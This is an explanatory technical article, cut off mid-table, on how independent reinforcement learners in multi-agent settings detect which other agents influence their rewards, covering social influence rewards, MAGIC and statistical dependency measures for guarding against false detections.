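# How independent reinforcement learners detect which other agents affect their rewards, and how they guard against false detections

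## What does it mean for one learner to affect another's rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, such as cameras around a square, robots in a warehouse or routers on a network. One agent's reward may then depend on what some of the others do. An agent that can tell which others affect its reward can take them into account and ignore the rest. Working this out from experience is error-prone, because an agent with no effect on the reward can seem to have one, either by chance or because its behaviour happens to correlate with something that does.

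### One agent learning alone

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the standard terms. At each time step, the environment is in a state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Because an action can affect later rewards, the agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

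The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that had the Q-values of the best policy would only need to take the highest-valued action in each state. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989 according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), estimates those values from experience. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects one entry:

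Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new state, minus the table's current entry. The learning rate α sets how much of that error is added to the entry. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0, an entry of 0 rises to 0.1 after a reward of 1, then falls to 0.09 if the next reward is 0.

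### Several agents, one environment

A Markov game, or stochastic game, extends this setup to several agents. They share one state, and each has its own set of actions and reward function. The next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. In most versions the agents act simultaneously, so none can see the others' choices before making its own.

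An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment. It runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards, with no central controller and no access to what the others are learning. Tan proposed the Q-learning version in 1993, according to *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

The trouble is that this environment does not hold still. As Murphy writes it, the chance that agent A reaches state s′ after its own action is an average over everything the others might do:

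T_A(s′ | s, a_A) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_A, a_others) · π(a_others | s)

T is the rules of the environment, which might never change. The weights π are the other agents' policies, which change whenever those agents learn. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*. Paper is the best move against an opponent that always plays rock, but it may no longer be the best once the opponent's policy changes, even though the rules of the game stay the same.

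### The box and the cameras

*On the Detection of Mutual Influences* (Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner, 2019) provides two examples that we will use throughout. In the box task, robots A and B stand at a box too heavy for either to move alone. Each can PUSH or PULL. If both push, the box moves forward and each robot gets a reward of 1. Otherwise, each gets 0.

Suppose B pushes one time in ten. With γ = 0, A's Q-value for PUSH is 0.1. If B improves and pushes nine times in ten, that Q-value rises to 0.9, even though A's behavior and the box's weight haven't changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the environment both stay fixed. A's table has entries only for A's actions, so it doesn't record the reason for the change.

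Rudolph and colleagues describe each agent by its configuration, the setting it has currently chosen, which usually has several components. In the camera network, a smart camera's configuration consists of its pan, tilt and zoom. Configurations are absolute, such as a pan of 90 degrees, whereas actions are often relative. Where a camera points after the action "turn left" depends on where it was pointing before.

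Cameras A and B are close enough for their fields of view to overlap. Camera C stands apart and cannot see anything that A or B could observe, whatever its settings. The network reconstructs passing objects in three dimensions, which requires more than one viewpoint, so a camera earns a reward of 1 for each object it observes at the same time as another camera. A floor plan would show that B can affect A's rewards and C cannot, but A has only a record of its own rewards and the messages in which B and C report their configurations.

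### Reward influence

The definition used here comes from Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, who take over an earlier condition by Guestrin and colleagues. Let Q_A(s, a_A, a_B, a_rest) be the return A can expect if all the agents take the listed actions in state s and then follow their current policies. A is independent of B if

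Q_A(s, a_A, b, a_rest) = Q_A(s, a_A, b′, a_rest)

for every state, for any two actions b and b′ that B could take, and for every combination of actions by A and the rest. If the equality fails anywhere, B has reward influence on A. In the box task it holds whenever A pulls, since the reward is then 0 whatever B does. It fails when A pushes, where B's choice makes the difference between 1 and 0, and one failure is enough.

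Unlike an independent learner's table, this Q_A includes B's action among its inputs. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) contrasts independent learners with a central learner, which makes decisions for all the agents and can store a separate value for each joint action, so it can compare outcomes across a partner's different actions. The independent learner's entry for PUSH is an average over whatever actions B took. A therefore doesn't have the quantity that defines influence and has to infer it.

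The condition is also very strict. Pieroth and colleagues test their methods on a game in which three agents collect coins on a grid. Some agents lose points when another takes their coins, but agent 1 never does. Agent 3 can still break the equality by standing in agent 1's way or reaching one of its coins first. In a crowded environment, most agents probably influence most others slightly, so Pieroth and colleagues also measure the size of the influence.

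Q_A depends on the policies all the agents currently follow, so influence can appear or disappear without any change in the environment. Suppose camera B wrongly concludes that C matters and starts choosing its direction according to where C points. C's configuration now changes what B does next, which changes A's rewards. By this definition, B's mistake has given C a real influence on A.

### The immediate and the delayed route

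B's action can reach A's return in two ways, and writing the Q-value out as one step plus the future shows where each of them enters:

Q_A(s, a) = R_A(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_A(s′)

Here a is the joint action, R_A is A's expected reward in this step, P gives the probabilities of the next state, and V_A(s′) is the return A can expect from that state onwards. On the immediate route, B's action affects R_A, and in the box task this is the only route. On the delayed route, B's action affects P. For example, if robot B parks across a corridor, A's reward in this step is unchanged, but ten steps later A has to take a detour. The Q-value includes both routes. Pieroth and colleagues work mainly with undiscounted long-run average reward, but their definition also covers the discounted case.

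Some measures cover only one route. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019) gives a formula for influence on immediate rewards, which sums the differences between an agent's reward given all agents' states and actions and its reward given only its own. *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) instead measures how strongly an agent's action affects the change in each component of the state, and counts a component as influenced if the result passes a threshold. In its example, one robot's walking has little effect on where the other robots are.

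A change in the state is necessary for delayed influence but not sufficient. If B moves a crate that A never needs, a measure of effects on the state will register the move even though A's expected return is unchanged.

### What reward influence is not

Three other relations between agents are easy to mistake for reward influence. One is action influence, the degree to which one agent's action changes the probabilities of another's next action. Another is correlation, a tendency of two recorded quantities to vary together. The last is harm or benefit, in the sense that A does worse or better for having B around. They often occur together, but each of the four can occur without the other three:

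- Reward influence. A earns 1 for guessing which of two lamps is on, and guesses at random. B now picks the lamp by tossing a coin, where a random timer used to do it. For any given guess, B's choice decides A's reward, yet A averages one half as before and B's choices show no correlation with A's rewards.
- Action influence. Camera A turns to follow camera B in a street where no objects ever pass. B's movements shape A's movements, and A's reward is 0 throughout.
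- Correlation. Rudolph and colleagues describe an agent that gets 0.5 in one configuration and 0.8 in the other, and switches back and forth between them. A second agent, with no effect on the first, switches in the same time steps, so its configuration tracks the first agent's reward perfectly.
- Harm. B's housing blocks half of A's view, whichever way B points. A would earn more if B were gone, but nothing B can choose to do makes any difference to A's return.

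The example of harm follows from defining influence by what changes when B acts differently, rather than by what would change if B were absent. A method can detect the blocked view by comparing A's rewards with those A would earn alone, but not by tracking B's configurations.

Influence also counts equally whether it raises or lowers another agent's reward. In the coin game, an agent can lose two points when another takes its coin, while in the box task, A can earn a reward only if B pushes.

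### What a learner gains by knowing

Ignoring other agents keeps the learning problem small, because the numbers of joint actions and joint states grow exponentially with the number of agents. Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that N agents with 10 possible actions each have 10^N joint actions. In one version of the camera network, Rudolph and colleagues allow each camera 12 pan angles, 3 tilt angles and 2 zoom levels, which makes 72 configurations. Each camera has 27 actions, since it can raise, lower or keep each of the three settings. If camera A considers only its own configuration, it needs a table of 72 × 27 = 1,944 entries. Adding B's configuration to its state increases the table to 139,968 entries, and adding C's as well increases it to more than ten million. Since C's configuration doesn't affect A's rewards, A would be learning the same values 72 times, each from roughly a seventy-second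 of the experience.

Ignoring an agent that does matter causes a different problem. In another example from Rudolph and colleagues, a two-man saw moves only if one robot pushes while the other pulls, and each robot gets a reward of 1 when the saw moves. If B chooses at random, a learner that ignores B finds that pushing and pulling both earn one half on average, so it has no reason to prefer either. A learner whose state included B's choice could earn 1 every time. The cameras have a similar problem, because the best direction for A depends on where B is pointing. In a six-camera version of the network, independent learners settled at an average reward of about 2, while cameras that took influential neighbours into account got above 3.

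A learner can also misjudge the effect of its own behaviour. Maisonhaute and colleagues imagine two agents that share a single reward for collecting resources. Agent A walks away from a resource just as agent B picks up another one. Both agents receive a positive reward, so A's algorithm makes A more likely to walk away again.

The box task, by contrast, shows that another agent can influence A's rewards without being worth tracking. Pushing is never worse for A than pulling, whatever B does, so A can learn the right action without considering B, provided B sometimes pushes. A needs to track another agent only when that agent's behavior changes which of A's own actions is best. Rudolph and colleagues say they are looking for this kind of influence, where components of other agents' configurations shift the learner's optimal configuration. The definition by Q-values is broader, so a detector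 can correctly identify an influence that is of no use to the learner.

### Some statistical vocabulary

A learner that looks for influence in its records is running a statistical test. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that another agent's configuration and the learner's reward are unrelated. A false positive, or false detection, is a finding that the other agent has reward influence when it has none.

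A p-value is the probability of getting a pattern at least as strong as the one in the record if the null hypothesis were true. Suppose that over ten steps camera A earned a reward in five, and camera C pointed north in exactly those five. There are 252 ways to place five north-pointing steps among ten. If all of them were equally likely, the probability of a perfect match would be 1 in 252, for a p-value of about 0.004. The probability that C is irrelevant is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible an influence was to begin with.

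Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a configuration X and a reward Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, and with this logarithm its unit is the bit, the information in one fair coin toss. If both robots in the box task choose at random, the mutual information between B's configuration and A's reward is about 0.31 bits. With the saw it is 0, because half of B's pushes and half of B's pulls earn a reward. Yet if A looks only at the steps in which A itself was pushing, B's configuration determines the reward completely and the mutual information is a full bit. Measuring dependence separately for each value of a third quantity, here A's own configuration, goes by the name of conditioning.

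All of these quantities measure association, not causation. For the two agents that switch in step, a long enough record gives an arbitrarily small p-value and a mutual information of one bit. A test is right to reject the null hypothesis of independence here, even though the second agent has no influence on the first agent's reward.

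## What does the social influence reward of Jaques and colleagues measure?

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a number on action influence. They used it as an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the designer adds to the reward from the environment. At each step an agent receives

r = α e + β c

where e is the environment's reward, c is a score for how much the agent's action changed what the other agents did, and α and β are weights. The purpose was to make agents cooperate, rather than to find out whose actions affect whose rewards. But an agent can compute the score from its own observations, so it is worth checking whether it could also tell a learner which other agents matter to it.

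### Scoring one action

Suppose cameras A and B can each turn LEFT or RIGHT, and B sees A's choice before making its own. B turns LEFT with probability 0.9 if A turned LEFT, and with probability 0.3 if A turned RIGHT.

To score its own action, A starts with B's action probabilities given what A actually did. It then works out what those probabilities would have been under each counterfactual action, meaning each action A could have taken instead. Averaging over all of A's possible actions, weighted by how likely A was to take each one, gives B's marginal policy. This is how B would appear to behave to an observer who couldn't see A's choice. The score is the gap between B's actual probabilities and the marginal ones:

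c_A = Σ_B D_KL[ p(a_B | a_A, s_B) ‖ p(a_B | s_B) ]

p(a_B | s_B) = Σ p(a_B | ã_A, s_B) p(ã_A | s_B)

Here s_B is B's observation and ã_A runs over A's possible actions. With more than two agents, the first sum adds up A's influence on each of the others. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions p and q is Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]. It is zero when the distributions are the same, and large when something likely under p is unlikely under q.

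If A turns LEFT half the time, B's marginal probability of LEFT is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. When A turns LEFT, its influence reward is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.4), or about 0.33 bits. When A turns RIGHT, its reward is 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.4), or about 0.27 bits.

The scores also depend on A's own habits. In the following table, B reacts in exactly the same way in every row:

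| How often A turns LEFT | B's marginal probability of LEFT | Score when A turns LEFT | Score when A turns RIGHT | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0 | never happens | 0 |

When A rarely turns RIGHT, doing so moves B far from its usual behaviour and scores ten times as much as turning LEFT. If A always turns LEFT, B's conditional and marginal policies are identical and the score is 0, even though B would react if A turned RIGHT. So the score measures the influence A exerts under its current policy, which can be less than it could exert. The Q-value definition of reward influence includes this potential influence because it compares any two actions the other agent could take, however rarely it takes them.

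### Why the average score is mutual information

Let z stand for everything about the situation that stays fixed. For the two agents' actions, the earlier formula for mutual information becomes

I(a_A; a_B | z) = Σ p(a_A, a_B | z) log [ p(a_A, a_B | z) / ( p(a_A | z) p(a_B | z) ) ]

The joint probability p(a_A, a_B | z) equals p(a_A | z) × p(a_B | a_A, z). Substituting this inside the logarithm cancels p(a_A | z), which leaves

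I(a_A; a_B | z) = Σ p(a_A | z) D_KL[ p(a_B | a_A, z) ‖ p(a_B | z) ]

Each term is the score for one of A's actions, multiplied by how often A takes that action. Each average score in the table is therefore a mutual information. An agent that maximizes its influence reward also maximizes the mutual information between its actions and the other agent's.

Jaques and colleagues base the reward on the individual scores rather than the average so that an agent can learn which of its actions had the effect. They also tried other measures of the gap between the two distributions and found that the choice made little difference.

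Mutual information is symmetric, so the average score doesn't show which agent influenced the other. In the camera example, we know that A influences B because A moves first and B sees the move. Someone who had a record of both cameras' movements but not their order would calculate the same 0.30 bits if B had led and A had followed.

### What has to stay fixed

Two cameras that turn towards the same passing car have correlated actions even if neither affects the other. To avoid mistaking such a correlation for influence, Jaques and colleagues compare B's action probabilities within a single situation, holding B's observation and memory fixed. The memory matters because their agents use a recurrent neural network, whose internal state carries information from earlier steps. If a comparison mixed steps in which B's memory differed, an earlier event that affected both agents could look like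 an effect of A's latest action.

In the basic version of the method, the training program has direct access to B's policy network. It can rerun the network with the same observation and memory, changing only A's action, so any change in the output is an effect of that action.

The basic version needs central access to every influenced agent's policy, which independent learners don't have. It also requires the influencers and the agents they influence to be separate groups, with all the influencers acting first. Otherwise two agents' actions could each depend on the other's in the same step.

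### Predicting the other agent from outside

Jaques and colleagues remove the need for central access by giving each agent a model of the other agents. This extra part of the agent's neural network predicts every other agent's next action from the agents' previous actions and the agent's own view of the environment. It learns by comparing its predictions with what the others then do. To compute its influence on B, A feeds in actions it could have taken and measures how the prediction for B changes. Because A's action now affects B's action at the next time step, every agent can influence every other, and none has to act first.

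The prediction is fairly hard because A's model has to capture, from A's own point of view, how A's action changes the environment, how B observes the result and updates its memory, and how B then acts. If the model is inaccurate, the influence scores are noisy, so Jaques and colleagues grant the reward only when B is within A's field of view, where the predictions are better. They acknowledge that this could encourage agents to stay close together, and consider that reasonable because people also like company. A more serious consequence for a learner trying to measure influence is that A's effect on any agent it can't see counts as zero, however large it is.

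A can't hold B's memory fixed because it has no access to it, but it can hold its own observation fixed instead. A common cause can produce a false link only if it affects A's action, which it can do only through what A has seen. According to Jaques and colleagues' analysis, holding A's current observation fixed is enough to block these common causes. Their model also receives A's memory state.

This works only if A has tried different actions in similar situations. If A always turns LEFT when a car appears on the left, its record contains no examples of what B does when A turns RIGHT. The model still predicts B's action in that case, but no data support the prediction.

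### The experiments in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games with five agents, where an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and an agent can't harvest while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when there are few other apples nearby, so picking too many destroys the supply. In both games, an agent earns more if it leaves the cleaning or restraint to others, but all the agents do badly if they all do this.

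For each method they searched over hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, and reported the best combination with five random seeds. They compared the results with agents trained by A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm at the time, and with an earlier method by Hughes and colleagues that penalizes agents for earning much more or less than the others. That method, inequity aversion, requires agents to see each other's rewards. The final collective rewards were:

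| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A3C, no added reward | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

All three influence methods beat plain A3C, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. Only the version with a model of other agents calculates influence without access to another agent's policy. It did best in Cleanup and worst of the three in Harvest. The Harvest results leave out any seed in which an agent failed to learn to collect apples. Such failures raise the group's total because one fewer agent is depleting the supply. When Jaques and colleagues weighted the total by how equally the agents shared it, the influence methods still did better.

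The first experiment also included agents that could see each other's actions but earned no influence reward. They did better than plain A3C and worse than the influence agents, so seeing each other's actions explains only part of the gain. In one Cleanup run, an influencer learned to move only when pursuing an apple and to stand still otherwise. Another agent, which couldn't see the apples from its position, could then use the influencer's movements as a signal that apples were present, so the influence on its actions came from useful information.

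In the second experiment, the agents could also send each other symbols. Jaques and colleagues used the influence reward only to train the choice of symbols, and trained the agents' movements on environmental reward alone. A listener therefore had no reason to react to a message unless doing so increased its own environmental reward. In Cleanup, the best setting used no environmental reward to train the choice of symbols.

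An agent's influence through messages was above its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps, and messages and listeners' next actions had high mutual information only in those steps. An average over a whole record could easily miss an influence that is strong but occasional.

Agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward. Over 100 combinations of hyperparameters and seeds, the correlation between how much messages influenced an agent and its own environmental reward was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages carried useful information. It is also the closest they come to showing a link between action influence and reward. But the correlation is across training runs with different settings, so a good learning rate, for example, could make agents both more responsive to messages and better at collecting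 apples, even if the messages didn't help them collect apples.

The third experiment tested the model of other agents. Learning to predict others might help an agent represent the game better even without an influence reward, so the comparison included agents that trained the same model without that reward. These agents did better than plain A3C agents but worse than agents that also received the influence reward.

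### Attempts to repeat the result

There is little independent evidence from the original games. Heemskerk (2020), in *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained several types of agent in Cleanup and Harvest, with and without intrinsic rewards, and found no conclusive evidence that the rewards changed the outcome. This is weak evidence against the influence reward, because Heemskerk used a different algorithm, PPO, with untuned hyperparameters, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest. *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, a copy of the two games' public code maintained by timf34, includes the model of other agents. Its documentation also gives results only for untuned PPO, and states that A3C "remains untested".

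*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results in other games, where simulated particles move around a plane. With five seeds, adding Jaques and colleagues' reward to a standard algorithm raised the final team return from 34.1 to 42.9 in a predator-prey task, and from 15.3 to 26.8 in a version with ten agents. In a navigation task, the return rose from −24.5 to −23.9, which is less than the variation between seeds.

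Better teamwork is only indirect evidence that the score measures influence well. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) lists several other reward bonuses that led to cooperation in Cleanup, including one that makes agents imitate how "nice" their co-players are. A bonus can help agents escape a bad pattern of behaviour even if the quantity it rewards has no special connection to the task.

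### Useless and harmful influence

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others in a non-cooperative way. The reward formula has no term for whether either agent is better off, so it counts influence from blocking another agent's path as well as from showing it where the apples are.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, make this criticism and propose a different objective. In their model, each agent tries to maximize its empowerment, which is the greatest mutual information it could achieve between its own actions and its own future state. Other agents' actions count as interference because they make an agent's future depend less on its own actions. This objective is closer to what a learner needs to know about its neighbours, since it includes the effect of their actions on the learner.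 But it measures the effect on the learner's state, which may not matter for its reward, and calculating it requires a known model of the whole system's dynamics.

Influence can also achieve nothing when agents spread it across too many parts of the environment. Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a task with two agents and two heavy boxes. The agents earn a reward only if a box reaches the wall, which requires both of them to push the same one for some time. Park and colleagues measure influence on each component of the state, such as a box's position, rather than on actions. They give a larger bonus for influence on components that rarely change and on those the agents have recently been influencing together. Agents trained with both adjustments solved the task, while those trained with only one, or with any of several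 earlier exploration methods, failed.

Yu and colleagues deal with harm and delay together. In their predator-prey example, one predator steps aside for a teammate, which changes little in the next step but lets the teammate reach a better position for the capture later. In another case, a predator disrupts its teammate's route and makes a capture less likely. A score based on immediate reactions would rate the disruptive move higher.

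MAGIC uses a learned model of the environment to predict what would follow from the action an agent took and from each of 64 alternatives. Every prediction starts from the same state and keeps the other agents' current actions the same. The predictions run for three steps, and after the first step every simulated agent follows its usual policy, so an effect can spread through the others' reactions. For each alternative, MAGIC then measures the distance between the teammates' final features, such as position and velocity, and those predicted for the action taken. It averages these distances to get an effect score c.

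Before turning the score into a reward, MAGIC multiplies it by a gate that depends on the team's advantage:

advantage = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the team's expected return, so the advantage is positive when a step turned out better than expected. MAGIC rescales the advantages to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then uses a sigmoid function to convert each one to a gate between 0 and 1. An average step gets a gate of 0.5, and a step one standard deviation worse than average gets about 0.27. A harmful action therefore earns a smaller bonus, but the bonus never becomes a penalty.

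In the predator-prey task, MAGIC reached a final return of 57.6, compared with 42.9 for Jaques and colleagues' reward. MAGIC's return fell to 47.3 without the gate and to 41.8 with the gate but only one step of prediction, so looking ahead mattered more than filtering out harm in this task. On three maps from the video game StarCraft II, the average win rate was 88.8% for the full method, 84.4% without the gate, 82.5% with one step of prediction and 75.6% for the underlying algorithm alone.

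Predicting further ahead eventually makes the score worse. When Yu and colleagues increased the prediction from three steps to ten, the average win rate on those maps fell to 68.2%, below that of the algorithm with no influence reward. They also tested how well the model's predictions separated actions with large effects from those with small ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The result fell from 0.90 at three steps to 0.49 at ten. At ten steps, the distance between two predicted futures was therefore almost unrelated to the action's real effect, and a learner that relied on it would mistake prediction error for influence.

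MAGIC also needs centralized training and a reward that the whole team shares, and its gate depends on how well the step goes for the team as a whole. Suppose agent A sends agent B on a detour just as agent C catches the prey. A gets a large bonus because it had a large effect on B and the step went well for the team, even though the detour contributed nothing.

Yu and colleagues tried a gate that avoids this. It compares the team's expected return after the agent's actual action with the expected return after the alternatives, with the other agents' actions held fixed. In training, it did slightly worse than the shared gate, with a return of 55.9 in the predator-prey task. It is more informative as a measurement because it isolates the effect of one agent's action on the return.

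### High action influence, no reward influence

The influence reward measures how much A affects B's actions. To decide whether to take B into account, A needs to estimate how much B affects A's rewards, and either effect can be large when the other is zero.

A test by Jaques and colleagues comes close to the first of these cases. One agent is locked in a box, while another is free to eat apples that never run out. The free agent can open the box but gains no apples by doing so. Plain A3C agents never opened it, whereas an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, and its influence score rose sharply when it did. The released agent can then eat, so its rescuer has affected its rewards. But because the apples never run out, the released agent's choices make little difference to the rescuer's own reward.

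In the camera network, suppose that camera C, the one standing apart, copies A. A points north or south equally often, and C points the same way 95% of the time. C's marginal probability of pointing north is 0.5, so A's influence score is 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.5), or about 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. If A and B ignore C, nothing C does affects A's reward. If A used the score to decide which cameras to track, it would add C to its state unnecessarily.

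For the reverse case, suppose robot B in the box task tosses a coin to decide whether to push. B is equally likely to push whatever A does, so A's influence score is 0. But when A pushes, B's choice determines whether A gets a reward of 1 or 0. If A ignored every agent with a low score, it would miss the only other agent that affects its reward.

A could easily use the same formula to measure B's influence on A's actions, since A has access to its own policy, but this would only tell A which agents it already responds to. If A were an independent learner whose table had no entry for B's configuration, B would score 0 however important it was. If A had started reacting to C by mistake, C would get a high score, which would seem to confirm the mistake.

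### Turning the formula round

To measure the effect on its own reward, A can keep the structure of the formula and replace B's action with r_A, the reward A receives:

D_KL[ p(r_A | a_A, a_B, s) ‖ Σ p(r_A | a_A, ã_B, s) p(ã_B | s) ]

The counterfactual actions are now B's, and A's own action stays fixed along with the state. The score compares the rewards A could expect given B's action with those it could expect without knowing that action. By the same derivation as before, the score's average over B's actions is the mutual information between B's action and A's reward, conditional on A's action and the state.

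The scores are now correct in both constructed cases. Camera C scores 0 because A's reward has the same distribution wherever C points. Robot B chooses by tossing a coin, so when A pushes, A's reward is 1 with probability one half if B's choice is unknown. Knowing B's choice makes the reward certain: 1 if B pushes and 0 if B pulls. B therefore scores 1 bit for either choice. When A pulls, its reward is 0 whatever B does, so B scores 0.

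One remaining problem is that bits don't measure how much reward is at stake. If B's choice determined whether A got 1.00 or 1.01, the score would still be a full bit. A can avoid this by comparing expected returns:

Q_A(s, a_A, a_B) − Σ Q_A(s, a_A, ã_B) p(ã_B | s)

With A pushing, this gives +0.5 when B pushes and −0.5 when B pulls. In the example with rewards of 1.00 and 1.01, it gives ±0.005. It also includes delayed effects, unlike the version with immediate rewards. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) uses a related idea, in which an agent tracks how much another's actions have raised or lowered its expected return and reciprocates.

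The new formula is harder to compute reliably than the original. When A measures its effect on B, it knows what it had seen before acting, so it can hold that fixed, and it can try a different action next time to see what happens. When A measures B's effect on its own reward, it doesn't know what B had seen or remembered, so something that affected both B's choice and A's reward can look like influence. A also can't make B try a different action. It has to wait until B's configuration changes for some other reason, and then look for a difference in its own rewards.

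## How can a learner test its reward record against other agents' configurations?

Camera A can log its own reward and the configurations of all three cameras at each time step. If B affects A's rewards, they will usually differ between the time steps when B pointed north and those when B pointed south. Rudolph and colleagues built a detection method on this comparison. Rudolph's doctoral thesis, *Mutual Influences in Self-adaptive and Autonomously Learning Systems* (2020), adds worked calculations and a test of delayed effects.

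### From a log to a decision

The method has five steps:

1. Observe: A records its own configuration and reward.
2. Distribute: the agents send each other their configurations.
3. Estimate: for each component of B's configuration, A calculates a dependency measure between that component and its own reward.
4. Evaluate: A decides which of the values are high enough to matter, for example by comparing them with the value for a notional agent, a simulated agent that has no effect on anyone's reward.
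5. Adapt: a designer changes A's control program, or A adds the influential component to its own state.

A designer can go through these steps once with a log from a prototype, or the agents can repeat them while they operate. A tests B's pan, tilt and zoom separately because some of them may not affect A's rewards. Adding only B's pan to A's state makes A's table 12 times larger, while adding all three would make it 72 times larger.

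A doesn't need to know B's rewards, observations or policy. B can run a different learning algorithm or none at all, as long as it reports its configuration and changes it from time to time. The calculation uses nothing from inside A's learning algorithm, so A can use any algorithm too. By contrast, one earlier method that Rudolph and colleagues review handles only discrete states and actions, and was demonstrated only with Q-learning. It compares the expected reward from joint decisions with that from independent ones.

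Each agent needs its own reward. If all the agents receive the same team reward, A can find out which agents affect the team's result but not which ones affect A in particular.

Something A doesn't know about could still have affected both B's choice and A's reward. Rudolph and colleagues' first experiments avoid this problem by having every agent draw a new configuration at random in every time step, independently of the others. Nothing in the environment then affects B's choice, so any genuine dependence between B's configuration and A's reward in the same step must be an effect of B. Randomized medical trials rely on the same logic. Agents choose less and less at random as they learn, so a dependence in their logs could have another cause.

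### What each measure can detect

The best-known dependency measure is the Pearson correlation. For time steps with configuration values x_i and rewards y_i, whose averages are x̄ and ȳ, it is

correlation = Σ (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[ Σ (x_i − x̄)² · Σ (y_i − ȳ)² ]

The result lies between −1 and 1. A positive result means A's reward tends to be above average when B's setting is above average, and a negative result means it tends to be below average when B's setting is above average. Either sign indicates a dependence, so A should compare absolute values.

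The Pearson correlation is quick to calculate but reliably detects only linear relations. Suppose B points at 0, 90 or 180 degrees equally often, and A earns a reward of 1 only when B points at 90. A's reward is the same at 0 and 180 degrees, so the terms for those angles cancel out and the correlation is exactly 0, even though B's pan completely determines A's reward.

Two other measures use only the order of the values. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the values' ranks. The Kendall correlation takes the number of pairs of time steps in which the step with the higher setting also had the higher reward, subtracts the number in which it had the lower reward, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both measures can detect any relation that consistently rises or falls, even if it is curved. In the 90-degree example, the reward first rises and then falls, so both give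 0.

Distance covariance, which Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov introduced in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2007), can detect any kind of dependence. It compares how far apart B's settings were in each pair of time steps with how far apart A's rewards were. After adjusting both sets of distances for their averages, it multiplies them pair by pair and averages the products. The true value is zero only if the two quantities are independent, and it is positive in the 90-degree example. *Brownian distance covariance* (2010) reports simulations in which a test based on this measure was better at detecting relations that both rise and fall than the parametric and rank-based tests it was compared with. The drawback is that a log of 10,000 steps contains about 50 million pairs, and the averages change whenever A adds a step.

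Mutual information can also detect any dependence. When settings and rewards are discrete, A only needs to count how often each combination occurs, and it can update the counts after every step. The settings don't need an order, so A can use this measure for a choice between a drill and a saw. It also avoids a problem with angles. Pans of 359 and 1 degrees point in almost the same direction, but the other measures would treat them as far apart if A entered them as ordinary numbers.

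One disadvantage of mutual information is that its maximum depends on the number of settings. If A's reward varies enough, it can reach 1 bit for a zoom with two levels and about 3.6 bits for a pan with twelve angles. A higher value for the pan therefore doesn't necessarily mean a closer relation to A's reward.

Counting doesn't work for continuous settings because the same value hardly ever occurs twice. A can instead sort the values into bins or use an estimator based on the distances between neighbouring samples. The result of binning may depend heavily on where the bin boundaries lie. The maximal information coefficient addresses this by searching for the bins that give the highest mutual information. It then divides that value by the maximum possible for that number of bins, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

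This search must limit the number of bins, because with one bin per sample even unrelated data would score high. *A Mutual Influence-based Learning Algorithm* (Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner, 2016) gives the usual limit for a log of N steps: the number of setting bins times the number of reward bins must stay below N^0.6. For 1,000 steps, this is about 63. Trying every permitted set of bins would still take too long, so in practice the search uses a shortcut.

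| Measure | Relations it can detect | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson correlation | Linear | Can miss curved relations entirely |
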